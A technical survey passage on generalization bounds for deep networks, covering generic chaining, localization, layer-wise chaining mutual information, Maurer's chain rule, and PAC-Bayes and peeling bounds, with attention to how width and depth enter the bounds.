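In the two-layer example, this raises the confidence term from 0.017 to 0.056. The complexity term rises from 550 to about 1,900, because the margin levels differ by factors of two and a spacing of 1/2 is coarse relative to norms of 1.

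Yang points out that the printed proof doesn't properly handle very large margins, and repairs it by allowing margin levels in both directions. Yang also drops the levels for the data norm, which are unnecessary because the bound already uses the Rademacher complexity of the observed sample.

The final theorem holds for every margin $\gamma>0$ and all weight matrices at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error probability is at most

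$$\hat R_\gamma+\widetilde O\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F\,R_A\ln W}{\gamma n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\Big),$$

where $R_A$ is the spectral complexity of the trained network and $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. For inputs of bounded length the first term in the brackets falls as $1/\sqrt n$. If the reference matrices are all zero, multiplying the last layer of a ReLU network by a constant scales the margins and $R_A$ equally, so larger scores alone do not improve the bound.

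The notation $\widetilde O$ also omits the sum of logarithms over the layers. Bartlett and colleagues justify this in a limit where the weight norms tend to infinity. If the norms stay near 1, the sum grows at least in proportion to depth. With 50 layers, spectral norms of 1 and (2,1) distances of 10, the sum is about 1,020 and adds roughly 0.28 to the bound at 60,000 examples.

Long and Sedghi need a union bound over only one quantity, since their bound depends on the weights only through $\beta$. They use the levels $5\cdot2^j$, so rounding up at most doubles $\beta$ once it is above the lowest level. The extra term needed to keep the same overall confidence grows only as the logarithm of $j$.

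### Generic chaining

Dudley's method uses the same radius for every function at each step, which can be wasteful if only a few functions are hard to approximate. Talagrand's generic chaining lets the distances vary. Let $T_k$ be a set of at most $2^{2^k}$ functions, and let $d(h,T_k)$ be the distance from $h$ to its nearest member. Up to constants, the two methods bound the complexity by

$$\sum_k2^{k/2}\sup_hd(h,T_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sup_h\sum_k2^{k/2}d(h,T_k),$$

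each divided by $\sqrt n$. Dudley's bound, on the left, adds up the worst distance at every step, even if a different function is worst each time. Generic chaining adds up the distances for one function and then takes the worst total. For example, take $m$ perpendicular vectors with lengths $1/\sqrt{1+\ln k}$ for $k=1,\ldots,m$. Their entropy grows as $1/\eta^2$ over a range of radii that widens with $m$, as in a norm-based cover. Dudley's bound grows as $\ln\ln m$, while the expected maximum correlation with Gaussian noise stays bounded.

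When the random signs are replaced by Gaussian noise, generic chaining is exact up to a constant. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces the upper bound to Fernique in 1974 and the matching lower bound to Talagrand in 1987. Both used an equivalent form based on a majorizing measure, which is a probability distribution on the class. The paper applies this form to deep networks.

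Others have used generic chaining indirectly, through a chain rule of Maurer's. *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes* (2014) bounds the complexity of two composed layers by two main terms: the complexity of the lower layer times the Lipschitz constant of the upper layer, and the complexity of the upper layer times the diameter of the lower layer's output set. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) applies the rule to deep networks so that factors depending on rank and dimension do not multiply across layers. The proof of the chain rule uses majorizing measures and yields large constants. One of these constants multiplies the inherited complexity at every layer, so the bound for a deep network contains a power of it. Maurer asks for a proof that avoids majorizing measures and gives smaller constants.

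### Localization and rates near 1/n

The Rademacher complexity of a whole class is computed over all its functions, including those with high risk, which training is unlikely to choose. Localization considers only functions whose risk is close to the best in the class. This helps if these functions also have similar losses on most examples. The Bernstein condition guarantees this by requiring the variance of the excess loss (the loss minus that of the best function) to be at most a constant times its mean.

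Consider the functions with excess risk at most $r$ in a class with $p$ parameters. Under the Bernstein condition, their losses lie within a distance of order $\sqrt r$ of the best function's losses. Starting the chain at this radius gives a complexity of order $\sqrt{pr/n}$, ignoring logarithms. We can shrink $r$ until it equals this complexity, which happens at $r=p/n$.

Localization helps norm-based covers much less. With entropy $Q^2/\eta^2$, each step of the chain adds $6Q/\sqrt n$ to the bound, even when the class is restricted to functions close to the best one. Localization then removes only about half of the steps and leaves the rate at $1/\sqrt n$, unless the near-optimal functions have a smaller entropy for some other reason.

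In *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) apply localization to flow matching, a way to train generative models. A network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to samples resembling the data, and the training loss is a squared error. Let $v^*$ be the ideal field, $v_0$ the best one in the network class, and $\varepsilon_{\rm app}$ the mean squared distance between them. For any field $v$ in the class,

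$$\mathbb E\|v-v_0\|^2\le2\,\mathbb E\|v-v^*\|^2+2\varepsilon_{\rm app}=2\big(\mathcal L(v)-\mathcal L(v_0)\big)+4\varepsilon_{\rm app},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the expected loss. This is the Bernstein condition up to an additive error, and it follows from the squared loss alone. With $p$ parameters, the resulting statistical error is of order $p/n$, up to logarithms and a factor for the Lipschitz constant of the loss, plus a constant times $\varepsilon_{\rm app}$. To reach a root-mean-square velocity error $\varepsilon$ above that floor, the number of examples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work. The result assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss.

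Offset Rademacher complexity builds the localization into the definition by subtracting a penalty:

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{h}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\xi_ih(z_i)-\beta h(z_i)^2\big),$$

where $\beta>0$ now sets the strength of the penalty. For a finite class of $N$ functions it is at most $\ln N/(2\beta n)$. The proof is that of Massart's lemma with $\theta=2\beta$, at which the penalty cancels the factor $e^{\theta^2h(z_i)^2/2}$. The cost of a finite class falls from order $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ to order $\ln N/n$.

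*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity for transformers. It bounds the expected excess risk by the sum of a constant times $(1+\ln N)/n$, a term proportional to $\eta$, and the approximation error, where $N$ is an expected covering number at radius $\eta$. If the weight matrices have limited rank, the entropy grows only logarithmically in $1/\eta$, and choosing $\eta=1/n$ gives a rate of $1/n$ up to a logarithmic factor.

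Two of their claims are too strong. They allow any Lipschitz loss, including the absolute error, without a Bernstein condition. Suppose that all inputs are identical, the predictions can take any value between $-1$ and $1$, and the label is $1$ with probability $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt n}$ and $-1$ otherwise. The best prediction is $1$, but when the sample size $n$ is large, about 16 percent of samples have mostly $-1$ labels, and training on them gives the prediction $-1$. The expected excess risk is then about $0.3/\sqrt n$, so a rate of $1/n$ is impossible.

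Their norm-based theorem also takes one logarithm too many. Under their own covering lemma for linear maps, the entropy grows as $1/\eta^2$, but the theorem contains only the logarithm of such an expression. With the full entropy, the best radius and the bound are both of order $n^{-1/3}$, which is worse than the $n^{-1/2}$ bound from ordinary chaining.

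## Chaining over layers

Chaining over layers takes its approximations from the network itself. Let $F_k$ be the network with the trained matrices $A_1,\ldots,A_k$ in its first $k$ layers and reference matrices $M_{k+1},\ldots,M_L$, which Asadi and Abbe require to be nonzero, in the rest. The chain leads from the fixed network $F_0$ to the trained network $F_L$:

$$F_L=F_0+(F_1-F_0)+\cdots+(F_L-F_{L-1}).$$

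This is the swapping argument for perturbed weights, with the reference matrices taking the place of the original ones. All networks with the same first $k$ matrices form one set, and these sets make up the $k$-th layer-generated covering. Each set at one level splits into smaller sets at the next, as in ordinary chaining. Since weights are real numbers, there are usually infinitely many sets at every level.

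### The size of each step

Suppose training keeps every layer close to its reference, with $\|A_k-M_k\|_\sigma\le\alpha_k\|M_k\|_\sigma$, and that the activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and map zero to zero. The networks $F_k$ and $F_{k-1}$ differ only in layer $k$, so the one-layer bound applies. Each layer $i$ below $k$ stretches the signal by at most $(1+\alpha_i)\|M_i\|_\sigma\le e^{\alpha_i}\|M_i\|_\sigma$. The layers above $k$ are all reference matrices, so they stretch the error by at most $\|M_i\|_\sigma$ each. With $\Pi$ for the product of all the reference norms, this gives

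$$\|F_k(x)-F_{k-1}(x)\|\le\beta_k\,\Pi\,\|x\|,\qquad\beta_k=\alpha_k\exp(\alpha_1+\cdots+\alpha_{k-1}).$$

Zero matrices would not work as references, because the networks $F_0,\ldots,F_{L-1}$ would all output zero and the last step would account for the whole distance.

### Mutual information in place of a count

The relative entropy $D(P\|Q)$ of two distributions is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ under $P$. The mutual information $I(S;V)$ between two random quantities is the relative entropy of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if they are independent, and at most $\ln N$ if $V$ takes $N$ values. Here $S$ is the training set and $V$ is the outcome of training, so the mutual information is zero for an algorithm that ignores the data and at most $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ for one that picks one of 1,024 networks.

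Mutual information can replace $\ln N$ in Massart's lemma. Let $X_v$ be random variables that depend on the data and satisfy $\mathbb E e^{\theta X_v}\le e^{\theta^2c^2/2}$ for every $\theta>0$, and let $V$ be the index that training picks. For any function $\varphi$, a standard inequality states that $\mathbb E_P\varphi\le D(P\|Q)+\ln\mathbb E_Qe^\varphi$. We take $\varphi=\theta X_V$, the joint distribution of $V$ and the data as $P$, and the independent version as $Q$. This gives

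$$\theta\,\mathbb E X_V\le I(S;V)+\frac{\theta^2c^2}2,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\mathbb E X_V\le c\sqrt{2I(S;V)}$$

with the best $\theta$. Massart's proof leads to the same expression with $\ln N$ in place of $I(S;V)$. The number of possible indices has disappeared, so it may be infinite. In exchange, the inequality bounds only the variable that training picks, whereas Massart's lemma bounds the largest of them all.

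Asadi and Abbe apply this to each step of the chain. The generalization gap of $F_k$ minus that of $F_{k-1}$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. If inputs have length at most $H$ and the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of output, we can take $c=\lambda\beta_k\Pi H/\sqrt n$. The fixed network $F_0$ has an expected gap of zero. Adding up the steps gives their theorem:

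$$\mathbb E\big[R(F_L)-\hat R(F_L)\big]\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\lambda\,\Pi H}{\sqrt n}\sum_{k=1}^L\beta_k\sqrt{I(S;A_1,\ldots,A_k)}.$$

The expectation averages over training sets and any randomness in the algorithm, so the theorem does not guarantee a small gap for a particular trained network. If each matrix comes from a finite list, we can recover a uniform bound by applying the theorem to an algorithm that always picks the network with the largest gap.

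With real-valued weights, the theorem is useful only for algorithms that add noise. If a deterministic algorithm's first-layer weights vary continuously with the data, the mutual information is typically infinite, and so is every term of the sum. The 2018 paper by Asadi, Abbe and Verdú that introduced chaining mutual information avoids this by chaining over scales. Its bound is $3\sqrt2\sum_k2^{-k}\sqrt{I(S;[V]_k)}$, where $[V]_k$ is the cell containing the outcome in a partition at scale $2^{-k}$. A layer-generated covering instead records the first $k$ matrices exactly, so its mutual information terms can still be infinite.

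### Rotations that halve the scale

The two kinds of chaining coincide in one example. Let $G$ be a random vector in the plane with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and let $t$ be the unit vector that maximizes $\langle t,G\rangle$. The maximum is the length of $G$, which averages $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$.

Asadi and Abbe produce the unit vectors with an infinitely deep linear network. Layer $k$ rotates its input by $\pi/2^k$ in either direction. The first layer selects a half circle, the second a quarter circle within it, and the first $k$ layers together an arc of angle $2\pi/2^k$. These arcs form the partitions that chaining over scales would use. Each reference matrix is the identity, and a rotation by an angle $\theta$ differs from the identity by at most $\theta$ in spectral norm, so $\alpha_k=\pi/2^k$.

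Each layer has two options, so the first $k$ layers carry at most $k\ln2$ of information, and the chain bounds the expected maximum by

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac\pi{2^k}\sqrt{2k\ln2}\approx4.98.$$

This is four times the true value, but a bound with a single mutual information term would be infinite, because the best $t$ determines the exact direction of $G$. The sum converges because the steps halve while the information grows only linearly. The calculation also uses the fact that rotations preserve length. The general formula for $\beta_k$ does not, and would multiply the late terms by up to $e^\pi\approx23$.

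Depth behaves like scale in this way only if later layers stay closer and closer to their references. If ten layers may each move by $\alpha_k=0.5$, then $\beta_k$ rises from 0.5 in the first layer to 45 in the last. The last step is then both the longest and the one with the most information, whereas chaining needs steps to get shorter as the information grows. If every layer may instead move by $1/L$, the steps are of similar size. If each of ten layers also adds the same amount of information, chaining gives a bound only 23 percent below that for a single jump of the same total length.

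The layers need not enter the chain in order from the input, and Asadi and Abbe note that each ordering generates different coverings. Layers whose weights move far but carry little information about the data are the best ones to put first.

### A temperature for every layer

Asadi and Abbe also turn the bound into a training objective. They use $\sqrt I\le\gamma_kI+1/(4\gamma_k)$, which holds for any $\gamma_k>0$. They also use the fact that $I(S;V)$ is at most the average relative entropy of the trained weights' distribution from any prior fixed in advance. The resulting objective is the training loss plus a weighted sum of relative entropies, one for the first layer, one for the first two, and so on. With a single relative entropy, the minimizer is the Gibbs distribution, which multiplies the prior density by $e^{-\hat R/a}$ for a temperature $a$. The layered objective leads to a multiscale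 Gibbs distribution with a temperature for each layer.

For two layers with independent priors $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, we first draw $A_1$ with density proportional to

$$Q_1(A_1)\Big(\int e^{-\hat R(A_1,V)/a_2}\,Q_2(V)\,dV\Big)^{a_2/(a_1+a_2)},$$

and then draw $A_2$ from the ordinary Gibbs distribution at temperature $a_2$ with $A_1$ fixed. The integral favours first layers that work well with many second layers, and a larger $a_1$ weakens this preference. For deeper networks, the procedure averages out the last layer, takes a weighted geometric mean of the result and the prior, and repeats this down to the first layer.

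In 2019 Asadi and Abbe tested the method on MNIST with a network of 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 softmax outputs, using squared loss. An outer loop proposed random changes to the first weight matrix. For each proposal, an inner loop of ten steps sampled second weight matrices and used them to decide whether to accept it. After 40,000 outer iterations, or 400,000 evaluations of the full training set, the training error was 0.052 and the test error was 0.067. These are probably average losses, because neither matches a whole number of misclassified images. They called the experiment a proof of concept and did not compare the method with gradient descent or with a single temperature.

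The experiment tests the sampler, not the generalization bound. It uses temperatures of $2\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-6}$, which make the terms $1/(4\gamma_k)$ very large. With $\lambda=1$ and images of length 10, the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible loss, once the second layer moves about 0.05 from its reference. A single random proposal for that layer has a spectral norm of about 0.3.

### Multiscale entropy and later work

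In *Maximum Multiscale Entropy and Neural Network Regularization*, Asadi and Abbe (2020) extend the method to other ways of removing detail, such as averaging neighbouring pixels. They relate the method to the renormalization group, a technique in physics that removes small-scale detail step by step. They also apply the method to residual networks, in which each layer adds $\tanh(A_ku_{k-1})$ to its input $u_{k-1}$. If every $A_k$ has spectral norm at most $1/L$, no layer changes its input by more than $e\|x\|/L$.

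For these networks, the multiscale Gibbs distribution and the ordinary one each have an upper bound on their excess risk. Let $D_k$ measure how much information it takes to describe the first $k$ layers of a good network, as a relative entropy from the prior. The ordinary bound is proportional to $\sqrt{D_L}$, and the multiscale bound to the average of $\sqrt{D_1},\ldots,\sqrt{D_L}$. This average is never larger than $\sqrt{D_L}$, because $D_k$ never decreases with $k$, but a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller risk.

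The difference is largest when a shallow network generated the data. If that network has depth $L/M$, we can represent it as $L$ layers of which the first $L-L/M$ do nothing. Ignoring the information needed to describe those layers, the approximate multiscale bound is $2/(3M)$ times the ordinary one, or one sixth for $M=4$. In a simulation, a four-layer network of width 10 was fitted to 30 examples from a two-layer network, using Gaussian approximations to the distributions. Intermediate settings had lower risk than both extremes, the ordinary Gibbs distribution and training only the last layer.

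Asadi (2023), in *An Entropy-Based Model for Hierarchical Learning*, writes that the multiscale Gibbs distribution cannot be sampled efficiently. The paper reverses the approach, starting from a distribution that a computer can sample and deriving the objective it minimizes. The model learns a smooth invertible function of one variable. Its first layer trains on the inputs closest to zero, where the function is almost linear, and each further layer trains on a wider range, so depth corresponds to scale by design.

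Asadi and Abbe abbreviate chaining mutual information as CMI, but CMI now usually stands for conditional mutual information, as in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026). Conditional mutual information measures how much the trained weights reveal about which $n$ of $2n$ examples were used for training. It is at most $n\ln2$, even for deterministic algorithms with real-valued weights.

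### Maurer's chain rule

Maurer's chain rule also gives each layer its own term, but it holds for all functions in a class at once. *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes* uses Gaussian complexity, $G(Y)=\mathbb E\sup_{y\in Y}\langle g,y\rangle$, where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. Let $Y$ be the set of outputs that the lower layers can produce on the whole training set, and $\mathcal F$ the class of functions that the next layer can compute. For any fixed $y_0$ in $Y$,

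$$G(\mathcal F(Y))\le C_1\,\mathrm{Lip}(\mathcal F)\,G(Y)+C_2\,D(Y)\,\Theta(\mathcal F)+G(\mathcal F(y_0)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(\mathcal F)$ is the largest Lipschitz constant in $\mathcal F$, $D(Y)$ is the diameter of $Y$, and

$$\Theta(\mathcal F)=\sup_{y\ne y'}\frac{\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\langle g,f(y)-f(y')\rangle}{\|y-y'\|}$$

measures how much freedom the upper layer has to vary the difference between two outputs. If $\mathcal F$ contains a single function, $\Theta$ and the last term are zero, and only the complexity of the lower layers remains.

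The proof chains over the points of $Y$ instead of covering the composed class. For each $y$, let $X_y=\sup_f\langle g,f(y)\rangle$. The difference $X_y-X_{y'}$ is at most $\sup_f\langle g,f(y)-f(y')\rangle$, which has mean at most $\Theta\|y-y'\|$. By Gaussian concentration, this supremum rarely exceeds its mean by much more than $\mathrm{Lip}(\mathcal F)\|y-y'\|$. The variables $X_y$ therefore behave almost like a Gaussian process on $Y$, scaled by $\mathrm{Lip}(\mathcal F)$, and generic chaining bounds their maximum. The means of these suprema add the term with $D(Y)$.

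In a network of $L$ layers, the contribution of layer $k$ is multiplied by $C_1^{L-k}$. In Maurer's printed proof $C_1$ exceeds 130, so in a ten-layer network the factor for the first layer is more than $10^{19}$.

The rule is more informative about shallow compositions. Maurer considers $T$ tasks that share a lower layer but have separate upper layers, with $n$ examples per task. The error from the shared layer falls as $1/\sqrt{nT}$ and the error from the upper layers as $1/\sqrt n$, so with many tasks the shared layer adds almost nothing to the error.

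Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes*, prove a version of Maurer's chain rule for random signs. This version avoids the extra logarithmic factor that comes from converting Gaussian complexity into Rademacher complexity. *A Gaussian Chain Rule Proof of the Banach Space Hanson Wright Bound* (2026) bounds quadratic expressions in random variables by applying Maurer's rule to linear maps.

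### Low-rank layers

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio apply Maurer's rule to ReLU networks in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*. For a linear layer of width $W$, $\Theta$ is at most $\sqrt W$ times the limit on the Frobenius norm. A matrix of rank $r$ and spectral norm $s$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $s\sqrt r$. For inputs of bounded length, their bound on the network's Gaussian complexity, divided by $n$, is of order

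$$C_1^L\,L\,r\sqrt{\frac Wn}\,\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i .$$

A bound with the product of Frobenius norms would contain the factor $r^{L/2}$, which is 100,000 for ten layers of rank 10. On the same class, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues is of order $L^{3/2}\sqrt{rW/n}\,\prod_is_i$, up to logarithms. Ignoring the factor $C_1^L$, the new bound is therefore smaller when the rank is below the depth. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that $C_1^L$ is an artifact of the proof.

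We can improve the dependence on rank. Their lemma on the diameter of the outputs contains a factor of $\sqrt{2r}$, but the outputs of any network in the class have Frobenius norm at most $\|X\|_F\prod_i s_i$, so the diameter is at most twice that, whatever the rank. This estimate replaces $r$ with $\sqrt r$ in the final bound, which then improves on the spectral bound by a factor of $\sqrt L$ at any rank, again apart from $C_1^L$ and logarithms.

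A layer of rank 1 helps more, because everything above it depends on a single number. For a network with one output, Pinto and colleagues can then use a result of Golowich and colleagues on Lipschitz functions of one variable. The layers above the rank-1 layer affect the bound only through their joint Lipschitz constant, but the complexity of the layers up to that point gains a factor of $(\ln n)^{3/2}$.

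## When width enters only through its logarithm

The bound of Pinto and colleagues for low-rank layers contains a factor of $\sqrt W$. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues contains only $\ln(2W^2)$, the cost of recording one draw in Maurey's lemma. Both bounds also contain norms, however, and norms can grow with the width. Width is explicit in a bound if $W$ appears in the formula, and implicit if one of the norms in the formula grows as the layers get wider. (The same distinction matters for sequence length in transformers.)

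### A random matrix

A layer is commonly initialized with a $W\times W$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance $1/W$. Each neuron has $W$ incoming weights, so its weight vector has squared length about $W\cdot\frac1W=1$, and hence length about 1. The (2,1) norm is the sum of these $W$ lengths, or about $W$. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about $\sqrt W$. The spectral norm is close to 2 at any large width. The matrix roughly preserves the length of a typical vector but nearly doubles that of a vector in the direction it stretches most.

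At width 1,000 the three norms are about 1,000, 32 and 2. With a zero reference matrix, the ratio $b_i/s_i$ in the covering bound is then about $W/2$, and for $L$ such layers the spectral complexity is

$$2^L\Big(L\,(W/2)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}=2^{L-1}L^{3/2}\,W .$$

A bound in which $W$ appears explicitly only as $\ln W$ thus grows linearly in $W$, apart from the logarithm. For a single layer, inputs of length 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, Maurey's lemma needs 100 million draws to approximate a matrix with a million weights, which gives an entropy bound of 1.45 billion. By comparing volumes, we can cover all matrices of this size with spectral norm at most 2 to the same accuracy with an entropy of about $10^6\ln41\approx3.7$ million, nearly 400 times less.

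The table compares four kinds of bound on a network of $L$ random layers, with inputs of length 1 and reference matrices set to zero. PAC-Bayes bounds add noise to the trained weights, and peeling bounds remove one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound on the generalization gap, omitting logarithms and constants. The last column assumes a margin of 1.

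| Bound | Explicit width | Norms that can grow with width | Factor for random layers | Ten layers of width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cover | $W$ | None | $LW$ | $10^4$ |
| Norm-based cover | $\ln W$ | (2,1) distances from the references | $2^{L-1}L^{3/2}W/\gamma$ | $1.6\times10^7$ |
| PAC-Bayes | $\sqrt{W\ln(LW)}$ | Frobenius norms, added over layers | $2^{L-1}L^{3/2}W/\gamma$ | $1.6\times10^7$ |
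| Peeling | None | Frobenius norms, multiplied over layers | $\sqrt L\,W^{L/2}/\gamma$ | $3\times10^{15}$ |

For these matrices, the only bound with no explicit width is by far the largest. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that we shouldn't expect norm-based bounds to beat parameter counting on unstructured random weights. Even if the product of the spectral norms were no larger than the margin, the norm-based cover would improve on parameter counting only if $b_i/s_i$ were below about $W/\sqrt L$. The PAC-Bayes bound would do so only if the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm were below about $\sqrt{W/L}$. At ten layers of width 1,000, these thresholds are 316 and 10, while the random matrices have ratios of 500 and 16. Trained matrices can meet the conditions if their rank is low, or if many neurons respond to similar directions or have small weights.

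### Measuring from the initialization

If the reference matrices are the initial weights, only the movement during training counts towards $b_i$. The theorem allows this because the initial weights do not depend on the data. If training moves each neuron's weight vector by 0.01, then at width 1,000 the (2,1) distance is 10 instead of 1,000, and the complexity term shrinks by a factor of 100.

At width 10,000, the same movement per neuron gives a distance of 100, so the dependence on width is still linear. The distance stays bounded only if the movement per neuron shrinks as $1/W$ or only a fixed number of neurons move appreciably. Bounding the Frobenius distance is not enough, because when all neurons move equally far, the (2,1) distance is $\sqrt W$ times the Frobenius distance. The Frobenius distance must then fall as $1/\sqrt W$ to keep the (2,1) distance bounded.

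The choice of reference does not change the product of spectral norms, which stays near $2^L$ if training moves the weights only slightly. Halving the initial weights would bring each spectral norm down to about 1, but each matrix would then halve the length of a typical signal. Ten layers would shrink the signal and the margins about a thousandfold.

### Gaussian noise in place of a cover

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a predictor drawn at random. We fix a prior distribution $P$ over the weights before seeing the data, and choose a second distribution $Q$ after training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error under $Q$ exceeds the expected training error by at most

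$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(D(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}} .$$

The relative entropy $D(Q\|P)$ replaces the metric entropy. If $P$ is uniform on $N$ functions and $Q$ always picks the same one, then $D(Q\|P) = \ln N$.

Neyshabur and colleagues apply this to ReLU networks with inputs of length at most $H$.

1. Rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm $s$, which does not change the function.
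2. Let $Q$ add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to every trained weight, and let $P$ be the same noise centred on zero. The relative entropy is then $\sum_i\|A_i\|_F^2/(2\tau^2)$.
3. With probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has spectral norm at most $\tau\sqrt{2W\ln(4LW)}$. The relative perturbation lemma turns this into a bound on the change in the output.
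4. Choose $\tau$ so that the bound is at most $\gamma/4$:
$$\tau=\frac{\gamma}{42\,LHs^{L-1}\sqrt{W\ln(4LW)}} .$$
5. Restrict $Q$ to the noise that satisfies the bound. No margin then changes by more than $\gamma/2$, so a guarantee for the noisy networks gives one for the trained network itself.

With high probability, the error probability is then at most the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, plus a term of order

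$$\frac{H}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\,L\sqrt{W\ln(LW)}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2}{\|A_i\|_\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/2},$$

apart from a small confidence term. The factor $\sqrt W$ comes from the spectral norm of the noise. To keep the output stable, $\tau$ must shrink as $1/\sqrt W$, which makes the relative entropy grow as $W$ and its square root as $\sqrt W$. A sharper estimate of the noise would not help much. A $W\times W$ matrix of such noise has spectral norm close to $2\tau\sqrt W$, so only the logarithm is loose.

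Since $\tau$ depends on $s$, which we know only after training, the proof repeats the argument for a list of possible values. About $Ln^{1/(2L)}$ values are enough, or 17 for ten layers and 60,000 examples, so the union bound loosens the result only slightly.

The constants are large. For two layers of width 1,000 with spectral and Frobenius norms of 1, inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.5 and 60,000 examples, the added term is about 260. It falls below 1 only with about four billion examples.

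The first version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound used the sum of all absolute weights, about 25,000 for the random matrix of width 1,000. The PAC-Bayes bound was better than that version for dense weights and worse for very sparse ones. The (2,1) version is at least as good as the PAC-Bayes bound for all weights, up to logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues show this by weakening their own bound in two steps. They first replace each (2,1) norm by $\sqrt W$ times the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large. They then replace $(\sum_ic_i^{2/3})^{3/2}$, where $c_i=b_i/s_i$, by $L(\sum_ic_i^2)^{1/2}$, which corresponds to dividing the error equally among the layers, and obtain the PAC-Bayes expression. The two bounds agree, up to logarithms, when all neurons in a layer have equally long weight vectors and all layers have the same ratio $c_i$, which is nearly true of random matrices. If one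 neuron in each layer has almost all the weight, the (2,1) bound is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt W$.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir avoid covers altogether in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. Suppose a ReLU network has one output, and let $a_i$ be a limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $i$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last layer contributes at most a factor $a_L$:

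$$\mathbb E\sup\sum_{t=1}^n\xi_tA_Lu_{L-1}(x_t)\le a_L\,\mathbb E\sup\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^n\xi_tu_{L-1}(x_t)\Big\| .$$

Let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of neuron $j$ in the layer below, and $v_t$ the layer's input on example $t$. Because the ReLU is homogeneous, the squared length on the right equals

$$\sum_j\|w_j\|^2\Big(\sum_{t=1}^n\xi_t\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_j/\|w_j\|,v_t\rangle\big)\Big)^2 .$$

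The numbers $\|w_j\|^2$ add up to at most $a_{L-1}^2$, so the sum is largest when one neuron has all the weight, and the number of neurons does not matter. A standard contraction inequality then removes the ReLU and introduces a factor of 2, after which the argument is repeated for the next layer down.

Doing this directly would give a factor of $2^L$, as in earlier work. Golowich and colleagues first put the supremum inside an exponential with a parameter $\theta$, as in the proof of Massart's lemma, and take a logarithm at the end. The factor $2^L$ then contributes only $(L\ln2)/\theta$, and the best $\theta$ gives

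$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\prod_{i=1}^La_i .$$

At ten layers, the bracket is 4.7, while $2^L$ is 1,024.

The peeling bound is good for networks with very few effective directions. If every hidden layer has one neuron, the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal, and the peeling bound is the product of norms times a factor of order $\sqrt L$. The covering bound multiplies the same product by at least $L^{3/2}$, since $b_i/s_i$ is never below 1 when the reference matrices are zero. But if each layer's Frobenius norm is $\phi$ times its spectral norm, the product of Frobenius norms in the peeling bound is $\phi^L$ times the product of spectral norms. For ten layers of width 1,000 with neurons of equal length, the peeling bound is smaller than the covering bound only if $\phi$ is below about 1.9, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random layers of this width have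 $\phi\approx16$.

A similar argument works if we limit the sum of absolute weights into each neuron. The largest such sum in each layer then replaces the Frobenius norm, and the factor for size becomes $\sqrt{L+1+\ln d}$ for $d$ inputs. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) gives a lower bound for ReLU networks with the same product of norms and no factor for width. Like the earlier lower bound for spectral norms, it comes from a narrow network that computes a linear function.

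The factor $\sqrt L$ can usually be removed. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) uses limits on both the Frobenius and spectral norms to improve the peeling bound. The new bound is never worse, and it does not depend on depth unless the two norms nearly agree in almost all of the initial layers.

Golowich and colleagues remove the dependence on depth in another way. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the product of the Frobenius norms and $\Gamma$ a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. The layers' ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm multiply to at most $M/\Gamma$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. For large $r$, that layer is close to rank 1. If a rank-1 matrix replaces it, the layers above compute a Lipschitz function of one number, and the complexity of such functions does not depend on depth. Choosing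 the best $r$ gives a bound of order $M\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}\,n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms of $n$, for inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1.

This bound contains neither width nor depth, but requires limits on products over all layers. If every Frobenius norm is at least 2, $M$ is at least $2^L$. Random layers give $M=W^{L/2}$.

### When width can disappear

Whether a bound can be free of width depends first on the norm. The Schatten $p$-norm of a matrix is the $p$-norm of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The Frobenius norm is the case $p=2$ and the spectral norm the case $p=\infty$. For every $p>2$, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound on the complexity with a factor of $W^{1/2-1/p}$. So in their setting, the Frobenius norm is the weakest of these norms that could give a width-free bound.

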